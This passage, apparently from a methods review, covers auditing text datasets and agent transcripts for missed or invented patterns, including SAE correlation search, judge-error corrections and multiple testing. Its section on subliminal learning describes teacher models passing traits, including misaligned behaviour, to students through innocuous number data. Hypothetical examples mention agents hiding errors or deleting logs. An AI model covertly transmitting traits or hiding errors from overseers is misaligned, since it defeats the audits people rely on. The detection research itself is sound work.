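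This only works if the analyst guesses the right group. Dubois and colleagues suggest several groups for agent runs, including tasks whose scores varied widely between attempts, runs that barely passed or failed, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them, although this would miss anything in the middle.

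### Filters that remove rare patterns

Most methods discard rare candidates to keep the list short. Bravansky's 5% threshold excludes a behaviour that appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts, however many texts the analyst collects. In the Qwen comparison, the same cutoff would have removed the finding about dangerous advice, which applied to 3.4% of answer pairs.

A minimum cluster size, like the one in Clio, is a fixed number of conversations, so collecting more data helps a rare behaviour reach it. But the labelling model still has to mention the behaviour often enough, and the clustering has to group enough of those mentions together. In 100,000 transcripts, a behaviour with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 occurs about 100 times. If the labelling model mentions it in 60 of those transcripts and the clustering puts 80% of the mentions together, the cluster has 48 members, and a minimum of 50 would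 remove it.

An analyst can keep the filter and still check what it removes by having a language model rate each discarded candidate for relevance to safety. This takes one call per candidate, which is far less work than judging each candidate on every text.

### Findings that change with the order of the texts

A language model may overlook a pattern even when every example is in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested this by planting correlations, meaning pairs of features that occur together more often than expected by chance. They mixed 10 texts written by a language model into 990 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of varied writing. Some planted texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. A third kind gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone, which correlated economics with both the tone and the political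 slant.

Researchers asked a language model to read texts containing planted correlations and list up to ten correlations, even small ones. They then shuffled the texts and asked again, ten times in all. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's word choice, to 0, so the changing order was the most likely cause of any change in the answers. The model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others.

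The SAE method recovered all of them. It records which units are active in each text, then scores every pair of units by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of texts in which unit $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which both are. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 50 contain emojis and 10 have both, the score is $\log 20 / \log 100$, or 0.65. Unrelated features score 0 and features that occur only together score 1, so a pair found in just ten texts can score as high as a common one. The order of the texts makes no difference, because the method processes each text separately and then counts.

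The method keeps high-scoring pairs whose labels differ in meaning, to exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". This filter could also hide a surprising link between two related concepts.

In a larger test, Jiang and colleagues planted texts at several rates in a collection of 10,000 and had the language model read the collection in ten batches of 1,000. The table gives the number of batches in which the model found each correlation.

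| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At the 1% rate, where a batch contained about ten planted texts, the model found the planted pattern 19 times out of a possible 40. It found baseball slang every time but Croatian emojis only once, so a pattern's frequency is a poor guide to whether a model will notice it.

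The low counts at 0.2% are partly due to sampling. A batch contained two planted texts on average, and if the texts were distributed randomly, about four in ten batches had fewer than two. The prompt asked for features that occurred together more than once, so the model couldn't have found the correlation in those batches.

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE. The language model succeeded only if one of its ten answers named the correlation, while the SAE succeeded if a relevant pair appeared anywhere in a much longer list, which a person would still have to search. The researchers counted a pair as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, and they chose those keywords knowing what they had planted. For the Croatian texts, a unit labelled "Russian" would have counted. The language model was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used for most of the study, and newer models may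 do better. But GPT-5.4 left out three of the 16 traits planted in the cover letters, so having a model read everything in one prompt is still unreliable.

A real dataset gave a similar result. Jiang and colleagues used the SAE to search 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, and found a correlation between mathematics in the prompt and a unit for "hope" in the answer. Many of the answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". This correlation was not among the 100 that the language model proposed for the same data. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding questions that had several parts and featured a character. The phrase is harmless, but a model could learn a harmful habit from its training data in the same way.

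### Concepts that a method can't represent

An SAE can only be used to find concepts that have a labelled unit. In the Goodfire SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, 4,015 of the 65,536 units (6%) have no label, possibly because Goodfire removed harmful features. Jiang and colleagues didn't confirm this, and nobody outside Goodfire can easily tell how many of the missing labels concern harm. A random 6% loss would matter little to a safety researcher, but if the unlabelled units include those for weapons or self-harm, the search could miss what the researcher is looking for.

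A labelled unit can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. In feature absorption, a specific unit activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a unit for apologies might stay inactive on "sorry for your loss" because a separate unit represents condolences. Counting only the first unit's activations would then undercount apologies.

The units also depend on the texts used to train the SAE. Goodfire trained its SAE on chatbot conversations. When Jiang and colleagues used it to search for texts with particular properties, it worked better on chatbot answers and reasoning than on biology abstracts. Before using an SAE on agent transcripts, an analyst should check that its units activate on a few known examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

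Embeddings have a different weakness. They mostly represent what a text is about, so clustering by them can scatter a behaviour such as flattery across many topics. Jiang and colleagues give an example, which they chose to show the SAE's strength. When they searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such a problem, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating the same French words.

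Language models can miss patterns. VibeCheck's proposer model, for example, overlooked facts that GPT-3.5 had made up. An author may also have written a text to influence its readers, including language models.

### Behaviour that never reaches the text

The model that assumed its user was a woman was a fine-tuned copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B. When Kempf and colleagues compared it with the original, both diffing pipelines reported only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

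Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But the comparison had used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of them as likely to bring out the assumption. The team had both models answer each of these 57 prompts 200 times. Judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the two.

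The original comparison had only one answer per prompt, so at this rate those 57 prompts would have produced at most about four answers that showed the assumption. The original model would have produced about as many, so there was almost no difference to find. A larger check with 513 especially suitable prompts, selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

The judges also had trouble recognising the assumption. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one travel article as assuming a female reader and another as not, although both recommended modest clothing in Morocco, "especially for women".

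In this case the prompts were the main problem, so a better proposer probably wouldn't have helped. Teams that are worried about a particular behaviour can write prompts that might elicit it. If they don't know what to look for, they can at least cover more situations, with questions about clothes, health, money and relationships. Kempf and colleagues didn't try examining the model's internals, but they think researchers with access to them could plausibly have found the assumption.

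Agent transcripts have the same limitation. An agent that would delete logs if it had permission will show no sign of this in a test that doesn't give it permission.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also change a model in ways that nobody would guess from reading it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

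1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else.
3. Researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

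Someone who used a language model to describe the training data would learn only that it consists of numbers. The effect also occurs when the data is code or written reasoning, and teacher models can pass on misaligned behaviour as well as a preference for cats.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested almost exactly this. They gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from number datasets produced by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and asked it to write a system prompt that would make the original model produce similar data. It could revise the prompt over many rounds, using a score for how well each version predicted the numbers. In 20 runs, it never named the animal. One of its prompts described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". On average, its prompts predicted the numbers slightly worse than no prompt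 at all.

The numbers do contain the information, but only in relation to the model that produced them. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's prompt and $s$ any other prompt. The average error when the original model predicts the data under prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\right].$$

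The first term measures the randomness in the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how much the predictions under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s$ is the teacher's prompt. So in theory, the teacher's prompt fits the data best.

Hu and colleagues used this to recover the trait. They adjust a set of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt until the original model predicts the data well, then prompt the model to write out its system prompt. They build the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that improve the predictions. The method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It requires access to the internals of the model that produced the data, so it wouldn't help an analyst who has only the text or doesn't know where it came from.

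#### How far the effect reaches

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. The teacher's prompt shifts the model's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers also learns the shift. The shift makes this model favour cats, so the student comes to favour them too. In a different model, the same direction would usually mean something else, so the effect mostly disappears when teacher and student come from different models.

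Their account also predicts which traits a student can learn. Adding the corresponding shift directly to the original Qwen model had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to love these animals.

Other findings make the effect look fragile. Both Nief and Blank found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one of Nief's experiments, a student model trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

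More recent work suggests the effect is broader. Hu and colleagues changed how the student trained and produced the effect in models that had previously shown no sign of it. One change that worked was training only the table that turns tokens into numbers, without LoRA. They also cite evidence that a trait can pass between different models when the data cover many subjects. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on seven new tasks.

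A student may learn something different from what its teacher was told. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of teachers that loved cats with students of teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat 42% of the time and the second 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic rather than the attitude towards it, but with the colour crimson, students usually did distinguish love from hate. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often increase too, sometimes more than the teacher's own trait.

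Developers who train on another model's output therefore can't rely on a clean description of the data. They can test the trained model's behaviour, but only for traits they think of. They can also examine how training changed its weights. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same model on several datasets from one teacher and look for a direction of weight change that is consistent across all of them, since the changes needed for each task should vary more. Strengthening the change in this direction made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. But the method always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait. Amjith and colleagues' method needs only one trained model. It translates the model's weight changes into words, and it identified the trait in nearly every student.

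### Why checking the findings can't reveal the misses

Suppose a method reports ten patterns and people confirm all ten, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 83% if the dataset contains 12 real patterns, but only 10% if it contains 100. Checking the ten findings more carefully won't show how many patterns the method missed.

Held-out data, significance tests and human review of the findings can't reveal patterns the method missed, because they only check statements it has already produced. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show whether a real difference went undetected. To estimate misses, an analyst needs information from outside the method's findings, such as patterns already known to be in the data or texts the method passed over.

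### Testing for misses

**Planted patterns.** An analyst can add known patterns to a copy of the dataset and run the whole procedure on it, including the filters. The test should cover several frequencies, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, because a method may miss every pattern at 0.1% even if it finds them all at 5%. Each frequency should have several patterns, because results can differ as much as they did for baseball slang and Croatian emojis. Even if the method recovers ten out of ten, its true recovery rate for similar patterns could be as low as 74%.

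The person who decides whether a finding matches a planted pattern may be too lenient. The analyst can test for this by mixing in descriptions of patterns that nobody planted, since a lenient scorer will find matches for some of those too. When the method misses a planted pattern, the analyst can check each step to see whether the proposer failed to mention it or a filter removed it.

Planted patterns probably make a method look better than it is, because someone had to think of them and because a text that a language model writes to show one trait tends to show it strongly. Editing a few lines of real transcripts would be a harder and more realistic test than adding whole artificial transcripts.

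**Repeated runs.** Running the method again on shuffled data shows how much its findings depend on order. Combining the runs also finds some patterns that a single run misses. If a method has a 20% chance of finding a pattern in each run, and the runs are independent, ten runs will find it at least once 89% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a pattern that the method can never find, such as one that no unit in an SAE represents.

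**Unflagged texts.** To estimate how many cases a scanner missed, a person can read a random sample of the texts it did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, all correctly, and a person reads 300 of the other 9,800 without finding a case. About 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 98, could still be cases, so the scanner's recall could be as low as 67%. To show that the scanner missed no more than about ten cases, the person would have to read nearly 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find none.

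A stratified sample can reduce this work by taking more texts from groups where misses seem likely, such as transcripts on which judges disagreed. The analyst then has to weight each group by its true size when estimating the total.

The same reading can test a method that looks for unknown patterns. The reader writes down anything unusual before seeing the method's list of patterns, then checks which of these observations are missing from the list.

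Using several methods can help because different methods miss different patterns. The SAE pipeline missed the fine-tuned Qwen's shorter answers, but in the comparison of the two Gemini versions it was the only method whose results explicitly included the preview's greater use of mathematical notation.

The overlap between two methods gives a rough estimate of how many patterns both missed. Suppose one method finds 20 real patterns, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second method then found half of the patterns on the first method's list. If it also found half of all the patterns, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both methods missed about five.

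This calculation assumes that the methods miss patterns independently, and the lists can't show whether they do. Some patterns are usually hard for every method to find, so the estimate is usually too low. Both pipelines found that the fine-tuned Gemma model gave shorter, repetitive answers. If they had shared many such findings, the calculation would have suggested that little was missing.

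## Patterns the method invents, and how to rule them out

If an analyst asks a language model for ten patterns, it will usually return ten, even if the data contain only three. False patterns are easier to handle than missed ones, because the analyst has a statement to test. The right test depends on how the false pattern arose.

### General knowledge in place of data

Without reading any failed coding runs, a proposer could guess that the agents skipped the tests, misread an error message or gave up early, and it would often be right. On the persuasion data described earlier, features that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any replies predicted the winning reply about as well as features drawn from the replies. Such guesses go wrong when a dataset is unusual, which is when the analyst most needs an accurate description.

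Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, tested for this by altering a dataset so that the usual answers were wrong. Their system, DiscoPER, looks for patterns without being given a question. A language model writes a hypothesis and Python code to test it statistically. The code runs on one part of the data, where the system may revise it, and then only once on a held-out part. On both parts, the effect size must be at least 0.2 and the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, must be at most 0.05. The effect on the held-out part must also be at least 60% as large as the effect on the first part.

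The data were 800 wildlife observations from iNaturalist, a website where people record the plants and animals they see. DiscoPER found eight of nine patterns that Zhao and colleagues had taken from published ecology research. However, the language model might have learned these patterns in training, so Zhao and colleagues made a second version of the dataset with five well-known patterns reversed or removed.

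| Usual pattern | Pattern in the altered data | Change to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | No seasonal movement | Bird latitudes set close to the average for the species |
| Fungi appear in autumn | Fungi peak in spring | 70% of fungus records moved to March–May |
| More species near the equator | Fewer species near the equator | 60% of records from low latitudes removed |
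| Large mammals have wide ranges | Mammals have narrow ranges, insects wide ones | Latitudes redrawn for both |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | Plants peak in winter | 65% of plant records moved to November–February |

The language model still proposed textbook patterns, such as fungi peaking in autumn. Most of its proposals failed on the held-out data, and the supported ones matched the altered records. As the search went on, a smaller share of the hypotheses came from examining the data. This measure is rough because Zhao and colleagues counted a hypothesis as based on the data if the model used a tool to look at the dataset while proposing it.

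Ordinary code ruled out the false proposals by checking them against dates and coordinates. Checking proposals about a text dataset usually requires a language model as the judge, and the judge may share the proposer's assumptions. If both associate failure with giving up early, the judge may interpret an ambiguous transcript labelled "failed" as an example of giving up early. The experiment supports checking proposals against data, but it doesn't show that a language model judge would reject the same mistakes.

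An analyst can run a similar test on text by secretly swapping the "passed" and "failed" labels and repeating the analysis. If the proposer relies on the transcripts, its description of the differences should reverse. If it still reports that the runs labelled "failed" gave up early, it is probably relying on the labels. Hiding the labels from the judge prevents the same error in the checking step.

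Even a sound test is evidence only for the specific claim it tests. In one case, an image-reading model used by DiscoPER described the plants in photographs as "sessile and rooted in place". DiscoPER then tested whether mammals occupy a wider range of longitudes than plants, and the data supported this. The test didn't examine whether being rooted explained the plants' narrower range, and the records also depend on where people go to observe wildlife.

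A true pattern can also be too familiar to be useful. When Zhao and colleagues told DiscoPER to treat a few facts as already known, such as that monarch butterflies migrate, the share of its hypotheses that passed fell from 72.7% to 45.5%. One likely reason is that many of its earlier successes restated common knowledge.

### Labels that fit anything

A language model will label any group of texts. Given 20 random chatbot replies, it might produce the label "provide clear and helpful information", which also fits nearly every reply outside the group.

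To test a set of labels, the analyst can hide which group each text came from and ask a judge to sort the texts using only the labels. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, which they had grouped by ordinary embeddings. The judge returned 98% of the texts about counting objects to their original group and 94% of those about costs and purchases, but only 42% of those labelled as about time, distance and speed. With three groups, random sorting would return about 33%, so the last label barely described its group.

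They then grouped the same solutions using only SAE units related to step-by-step reasoning. One group contained solutions that used words such as "First" and "Then". The judge assigned 75%, 55% and 73% of the texts in these groups to the correct group. These scores are lower than the best scores for topics but clearly above chance, so the labels describe differences in how the solutions were written.

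A vague label can score well on its own group. Suppose one of three groups has the label "solves a mathematics problem" and the judge assigns that label to every text. That group gets a perfect score, while the other two get zero. The analyst therefore also needs to check what share of the texts assigned to each label belong to its group.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in tests of labels for SAE units. In a matching test, a judge reads a label and decides which of several texts should activate the unit. A label that is too narrow scores badly because it excludes some of the texts that activate the unit, but a slightly broad one can score highly because it covers them all. In a generation test, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the unit. This test is better at catching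 broad labels.

For example, suppose a unit responds only to the number 54 but has the label "mentions a number". The label could pass a matching test, because it fits every text that activates the unit and may exclude most of the random comparison texts. In a generation test, a model asked to write text that fits the label might mention three cats or the year 1987, and the unit would stay inactive.

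Requiring a strict format for labels can also make them less vague. Boggust and colleagues devised a small language where each label must specify an exact string, a word in any of its forms, or a category of words, and can also specify a context. A label for colour words in a political context would match "Green Party" but not "green apple". Across several tests, these labels were about as accurate as labels written as ordinary sentences. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that wrote sentences.

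### Testing many candidates

A precise label can still describe a difference that arose by chance. Researchers often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If an analyst tests 500 features at this level and none is related to the outcome, about 25 will appear significant.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives a larger example. Suppose an SAE measures 10,000 concepts in the texts of two groups, and the groups really differ on 100 of them. Even if the tests detect all 100, they will also flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Of the 595 apparent findings, 83% would be false.

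Retesting on held-out data removes most chance findings. If 25 of 500 features pass a test at the 5% level by chance, only about one of them should pass the same test on new texts. This works only if the analyst doesn't keep revising the features and testing them on the same held-out texts. If the analyst tests 20 independent revisions and none reflects a real pattern, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. DiscoPER avoids this problem by running each test only once on its held-out data.

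To measure how strong a pattern chance can produce, the analyst shuffles the "passed" and "failed" labels among the transcripts, repeats the whole search and records the highest score that any feature reaches. Any pattern found this way is false, because the shuffled labels carry no information about the transcripts. If the highest score exceeds 0.12 in only five of 100 shuffles, 0.12 is a reasonable threshold for the real data.

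Repeating the whole search 100 times takes many language-model calls. On held-out data, the analyst can keep the judge's existing answers and shuffle only the labels, without any new calls. When there are several attempts at each task, the analyst should shuffle the labels within each task. Otherwise, any feature common on hard tasks could beat the threshold only because hard tasks fail more often.

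The simplest way to correct the significance threshold for the number of tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by that number. With 500 features, each p-value has to be below 0.0001, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. With this stricter threshold, the analyst may miss weaker patterns that are real.

For exploratory work, Carlson uses a less strict rule that limits the probability of $k$ or more false findings to 5%. With $k = 5$, the analyst accepts that up to four findings may be false. His method also estimates how the concepts vary together, because a standard Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary when concepts overlap.

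He applied the method to two experiments on what people think causes inflation. In one, some respondents first read an account in which an expert blamed demand built up during the pandemic. In the other, some first read a news article about inflation. Respondents in both experiments then explained inflation in their own words. The table gives the number of concepts whose frequency differed significantly between groups. The third column gives the number of false findings to expect from uncorrected tests if there were no real differences.

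| Experiment | Concepts tested | Expected false findings without correction | Bonferroni | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account | 5,420 | 271 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| News article | 5,548 | 277 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

In the news experiment, the strict rules left three findings, none of them informative. One was the word "a" or "an" before "result". With $k = 5$, 17 findings remained, including concepts about supply and demand that the original study had also found. An analyst can be fairly confident that at least 13 of the 17 are real, but the method doesn't identify which ones.

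The number of findings can also exaggerate how much an analysis has discovered. In another experiment, people guessed why someone had joined a political campaign, and some had been told that the person joined after reading an article. The strict rule gave five findings, all about citing or reading articles.

These corrections cover only the tests on the list. Carlson's SAE had learned its concepts from other texts, so his data hadn't influenced which concepts he tested. But a proposer that compares passed and failed transcripts selects features that fit those transcripts. Correcting for the 500 features it wrote down doesn't account for the others it might have written down if chance had produced different transcripts, so the analyst still needs held-out data.

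The statistical guarantee applies to whether a unit is active more often in one group, not to whether its label is correct. Carlson therefore sets aside 10% to 20% of the texts, has Claude write the labels from the rest, and has Gemma use each label to predict where the unit is active in the texts set aside. He treats a label as well supported if these predictions are right more than 75% of the time.

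An accuracy requirement is weak for rare concepts. If a unit is active in 10% of texts, a label that fits no text always yields the prediction "inactive", which is correct for 90% of them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive texts, would be only 50% for that label. Carlson also defines precision and recall for labels but reports plain accuracy in his applications.

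### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can classify most texts correctly and still greatly overestimate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose agents hide an error in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, a prevalence of 1%. The judge's sensitivity (recall) is 90%, so it flags 90 of those 100. Its specificity, the share of ordinary transcripts it correctly leaves unflagged, is 98%, so it also flags 198 of the other 9,900. It flags 288 transcripts in total, which gives an estimated prevalence of about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

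| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hid an error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent did not hide an error | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 288 transcripts, but only 90 of them (31%) contain a hidden error. The apparent prevalence is 2.9%, nearly three times the true prevalence of 1%. Most of the flags are wrong because ordinary transcripts outnumber those with a hidden error 99 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

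If the analyst knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra recovers the true prevalence. Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share of transcripts the judge flags, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The flagged transcripts consist of the real cases that the judge detects and the ordinary transcripts that it wrongly flags:

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

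Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0288 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.0088}{0.88} = 1\%.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models. The analyst has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from texts that both people and the model have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the uncertainty in those estimates affects the result.

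#### Where the correction fails

For rare behaviours, the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If people check 300 ordinary transcripts and find that the judge wrongly flagged six, the estimated false alarm rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. The corrected prevalence in the example would be about 2.4% at the low end of that range and negative at the high end. In this case it makes more sense to have a person read all 288 flagged transcripts, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed cases to estimate.

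A negative result means that the judge flagged fewer texts than its estimated false alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) encountered this problem when using a judge to find similar pairs across different reviewers of the same paper. On human-labelled pairs, the judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its estimated false alarm rate was 3.2%. The analysis sets the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Its error margins account for chance in the selection of both the papers and the human-labelled pairs.

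The formula also becomes unstable when the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a chance error of one percentage point in the apparent prevalence becomes a ten-point error in the corrected prevalence. If the judge does no better than random guessing, the denominator is zero or negative and the correction is useless.

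The formula can't correct the apparent rate when a judge flags nothing, because it can't distinguish a batch with no problems from one whose problems the judge can't recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of agents that handle transactions over several turns, had one such batch. On other data, the judge's low sensitivity implied that the true rate was three to six times the apparent one. The paper treats this as a rough illustration, because sensitivity was measured by type of problem and the apparent rate by turn.

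The judge's error rates must also be the same on the new texts as on the labelled ones. In the earlier example of two chatbots that both refuse 20% of requests, the judge detected 90% of the first chatbot's refusals and 60% of the second's. Correcting each chatbot's result with the judge's sensitivity for that chatbot gives the correct 20% for both, assuming no false alarms. Using the first chatbot's figure for both would give about 13% for the second, so a false difference would remain.

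#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to correct the judge's rate without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge reads every text, and people label a random sample of them. The analyst uses the average difference between the people's labels and the judge's answers on that sample to correct the judge's rate on the other texts.

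In the example, suppose a person labels 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds 10 real cases (1.0%). The judge flags 29 of the same transcripts (2.9%), so its rate is 1.9 percentage points too high. It flags 2.88% of the other 9,000 transcripts. Subtracting 1.9 points gives an estimated true rate of 0.98%.

A later version adds a number $\lambda$ that controls how much weight the judge's answers get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

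$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(W_j) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(Z_j - \lambda\, g(W_j)\big),$$

where $W_j$ is a text, $g(W_j)$ is the judge's answer, $Z_j$ is the person's label, and $L$ and $U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled texts. The calculation above used $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies only on the human labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the judge's average contribution to the two sums cancels out.

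The estimate's precision depends on $\lambda$. In the example, the standard error from the human labels alone is about 0.31 percentage points. With $\lambda = 1$ it rises to about 0.49, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than information. The best value of $\lambda$, about 0.3, lowers it to 0.27, roughly what 300 more human labels would achieve, so the judge is useful here but doesn't replace most of the human work.

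The method works for regression coefficients as well as averages, so an analyst can also use it to estimate how strongly a behaviour is associated with failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that its confidence intervals are valid whatever errors the judge makes. However, the human-labelled texts must be representative of the collection, so the analyst needs new labels for each collection. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse labels from another model's transcripts, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of transcripts.

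### Changing the judge or the prompt

An analyst who tries several judges and prompts can end up choosing the result instead of measuring it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) tests how much these choices could distort conclusions on labelling tasks such as politeness, hate speech and emotion. It counts three kinds of wrong conclusion: finding an effect that isn't there, missing a real one, and getting the direction of a real one wrong.

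In 96.3% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. With only the top models, the figure was still 66.5%. At least one combination led to the right conclusion in 98.9% of cases with any model and in 95.1% with only the top models. For most questions, an analyst could therefore have reached either a right or a wrong answer by changing the model or prompt.

These figures show what is possible but don't measure how often a careful analyst would be wrong. The more combinations a study tries, the more likely at least one is to fail. Even an honest analyst who keeps editing the prompt until the results look sensible may be selecting the prompt that agrees with their expectations.

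The remedy is to choose the model and prompt by their accuracy on human-labelled texts before looking at the result of interest. Running a few reasonable alternatives and reporting all the results then shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. Agreement among nine of ten versions is reassuring, but it doesn't replace the human labels, because all nine could share the same error.

Shared errors are especially likely when the proposer and judge come from the same model family. Suppose a model tends to mistake polite refusals for sarcasm. As the proposer, it generates the hypothesis that a chatbot is sarcastic, and as the judge, it labels hundreds of the chatbot's replies as sarcastic. Two judges that each mislabel 10% of texts would both be wrong on 1% of texts if their errors were independent, but on 10% if their errors were identical. With identical errors, they would never disagree.

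Researchers often use the same model to write labels and to score them, as Boggust and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. This can raise a wrong label's score, even though the SAE objectively records which texts activate the unit. For example, if a unit responds to polite refusals and the model mistakes them for sarcasm both when labeling and when scoring, its predictions will match the unit's activity almost perfectly.

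It is unclear how much this distorts results in practice. Carlson's use of Claude to write labels and Gemma to score them is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may still make the same mistakes. Where possible, a measurement that needs no language model is better evidence. Kempf and colleagues, for example, counted tables directly to confirm the difference between two versions of Gemini. They also consider it essential for people to check any finding with serious consequences.

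### Testing a pattern by intervention

The strongest check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect follows. For example, Jiang and colleagues started with an odd correlation involving the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3's training data, which led to a prediction they could test on the model.

The correlation described earlier linked the phrase to mathematics in the prompts, and to lists and LaTeX. It didn't show whether Tulu 3 had learned the phrase or which part of a prompt might trigger it. The researchers therefore compared different parts of the training data and identified five prompt features that could trigger it.

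They then wrote new prompts in which these features varied and collected Tulu 3's answers. The model used the phrase when questions had several parts and a character, even if they were about coding, and used it less often when questions had one part and no character. Mathematics therefore couldn't be the whole explanation, although it was the most obvious feature the original examples shared.

This test avoids several of the problems above. The researchers found the pattern in the training data and tested it on new prompts, so a chance correlation would have been unlikely to reappear. There were only five candidate triggers, and a text search could detect the phrase without a judge. Changing the prompts also separated features that occurred together in the training data.

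The link to the training data is less certain than the effect of the prompts. Jiang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used the phrase, so not all Llama models use it. But Tulu 3 was trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the Instruct version was trained further in its own way. The most direct test would be to retrain Tulu 3 without the phrase in its data and see whether the model still uses it.

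The phrase's origin supports the training explanation. The model that generated the mathematics examples had been instructed to include the phrase as part of the answer format. It is unclear whether Tulu 3's developers wanted their model to learn it too.

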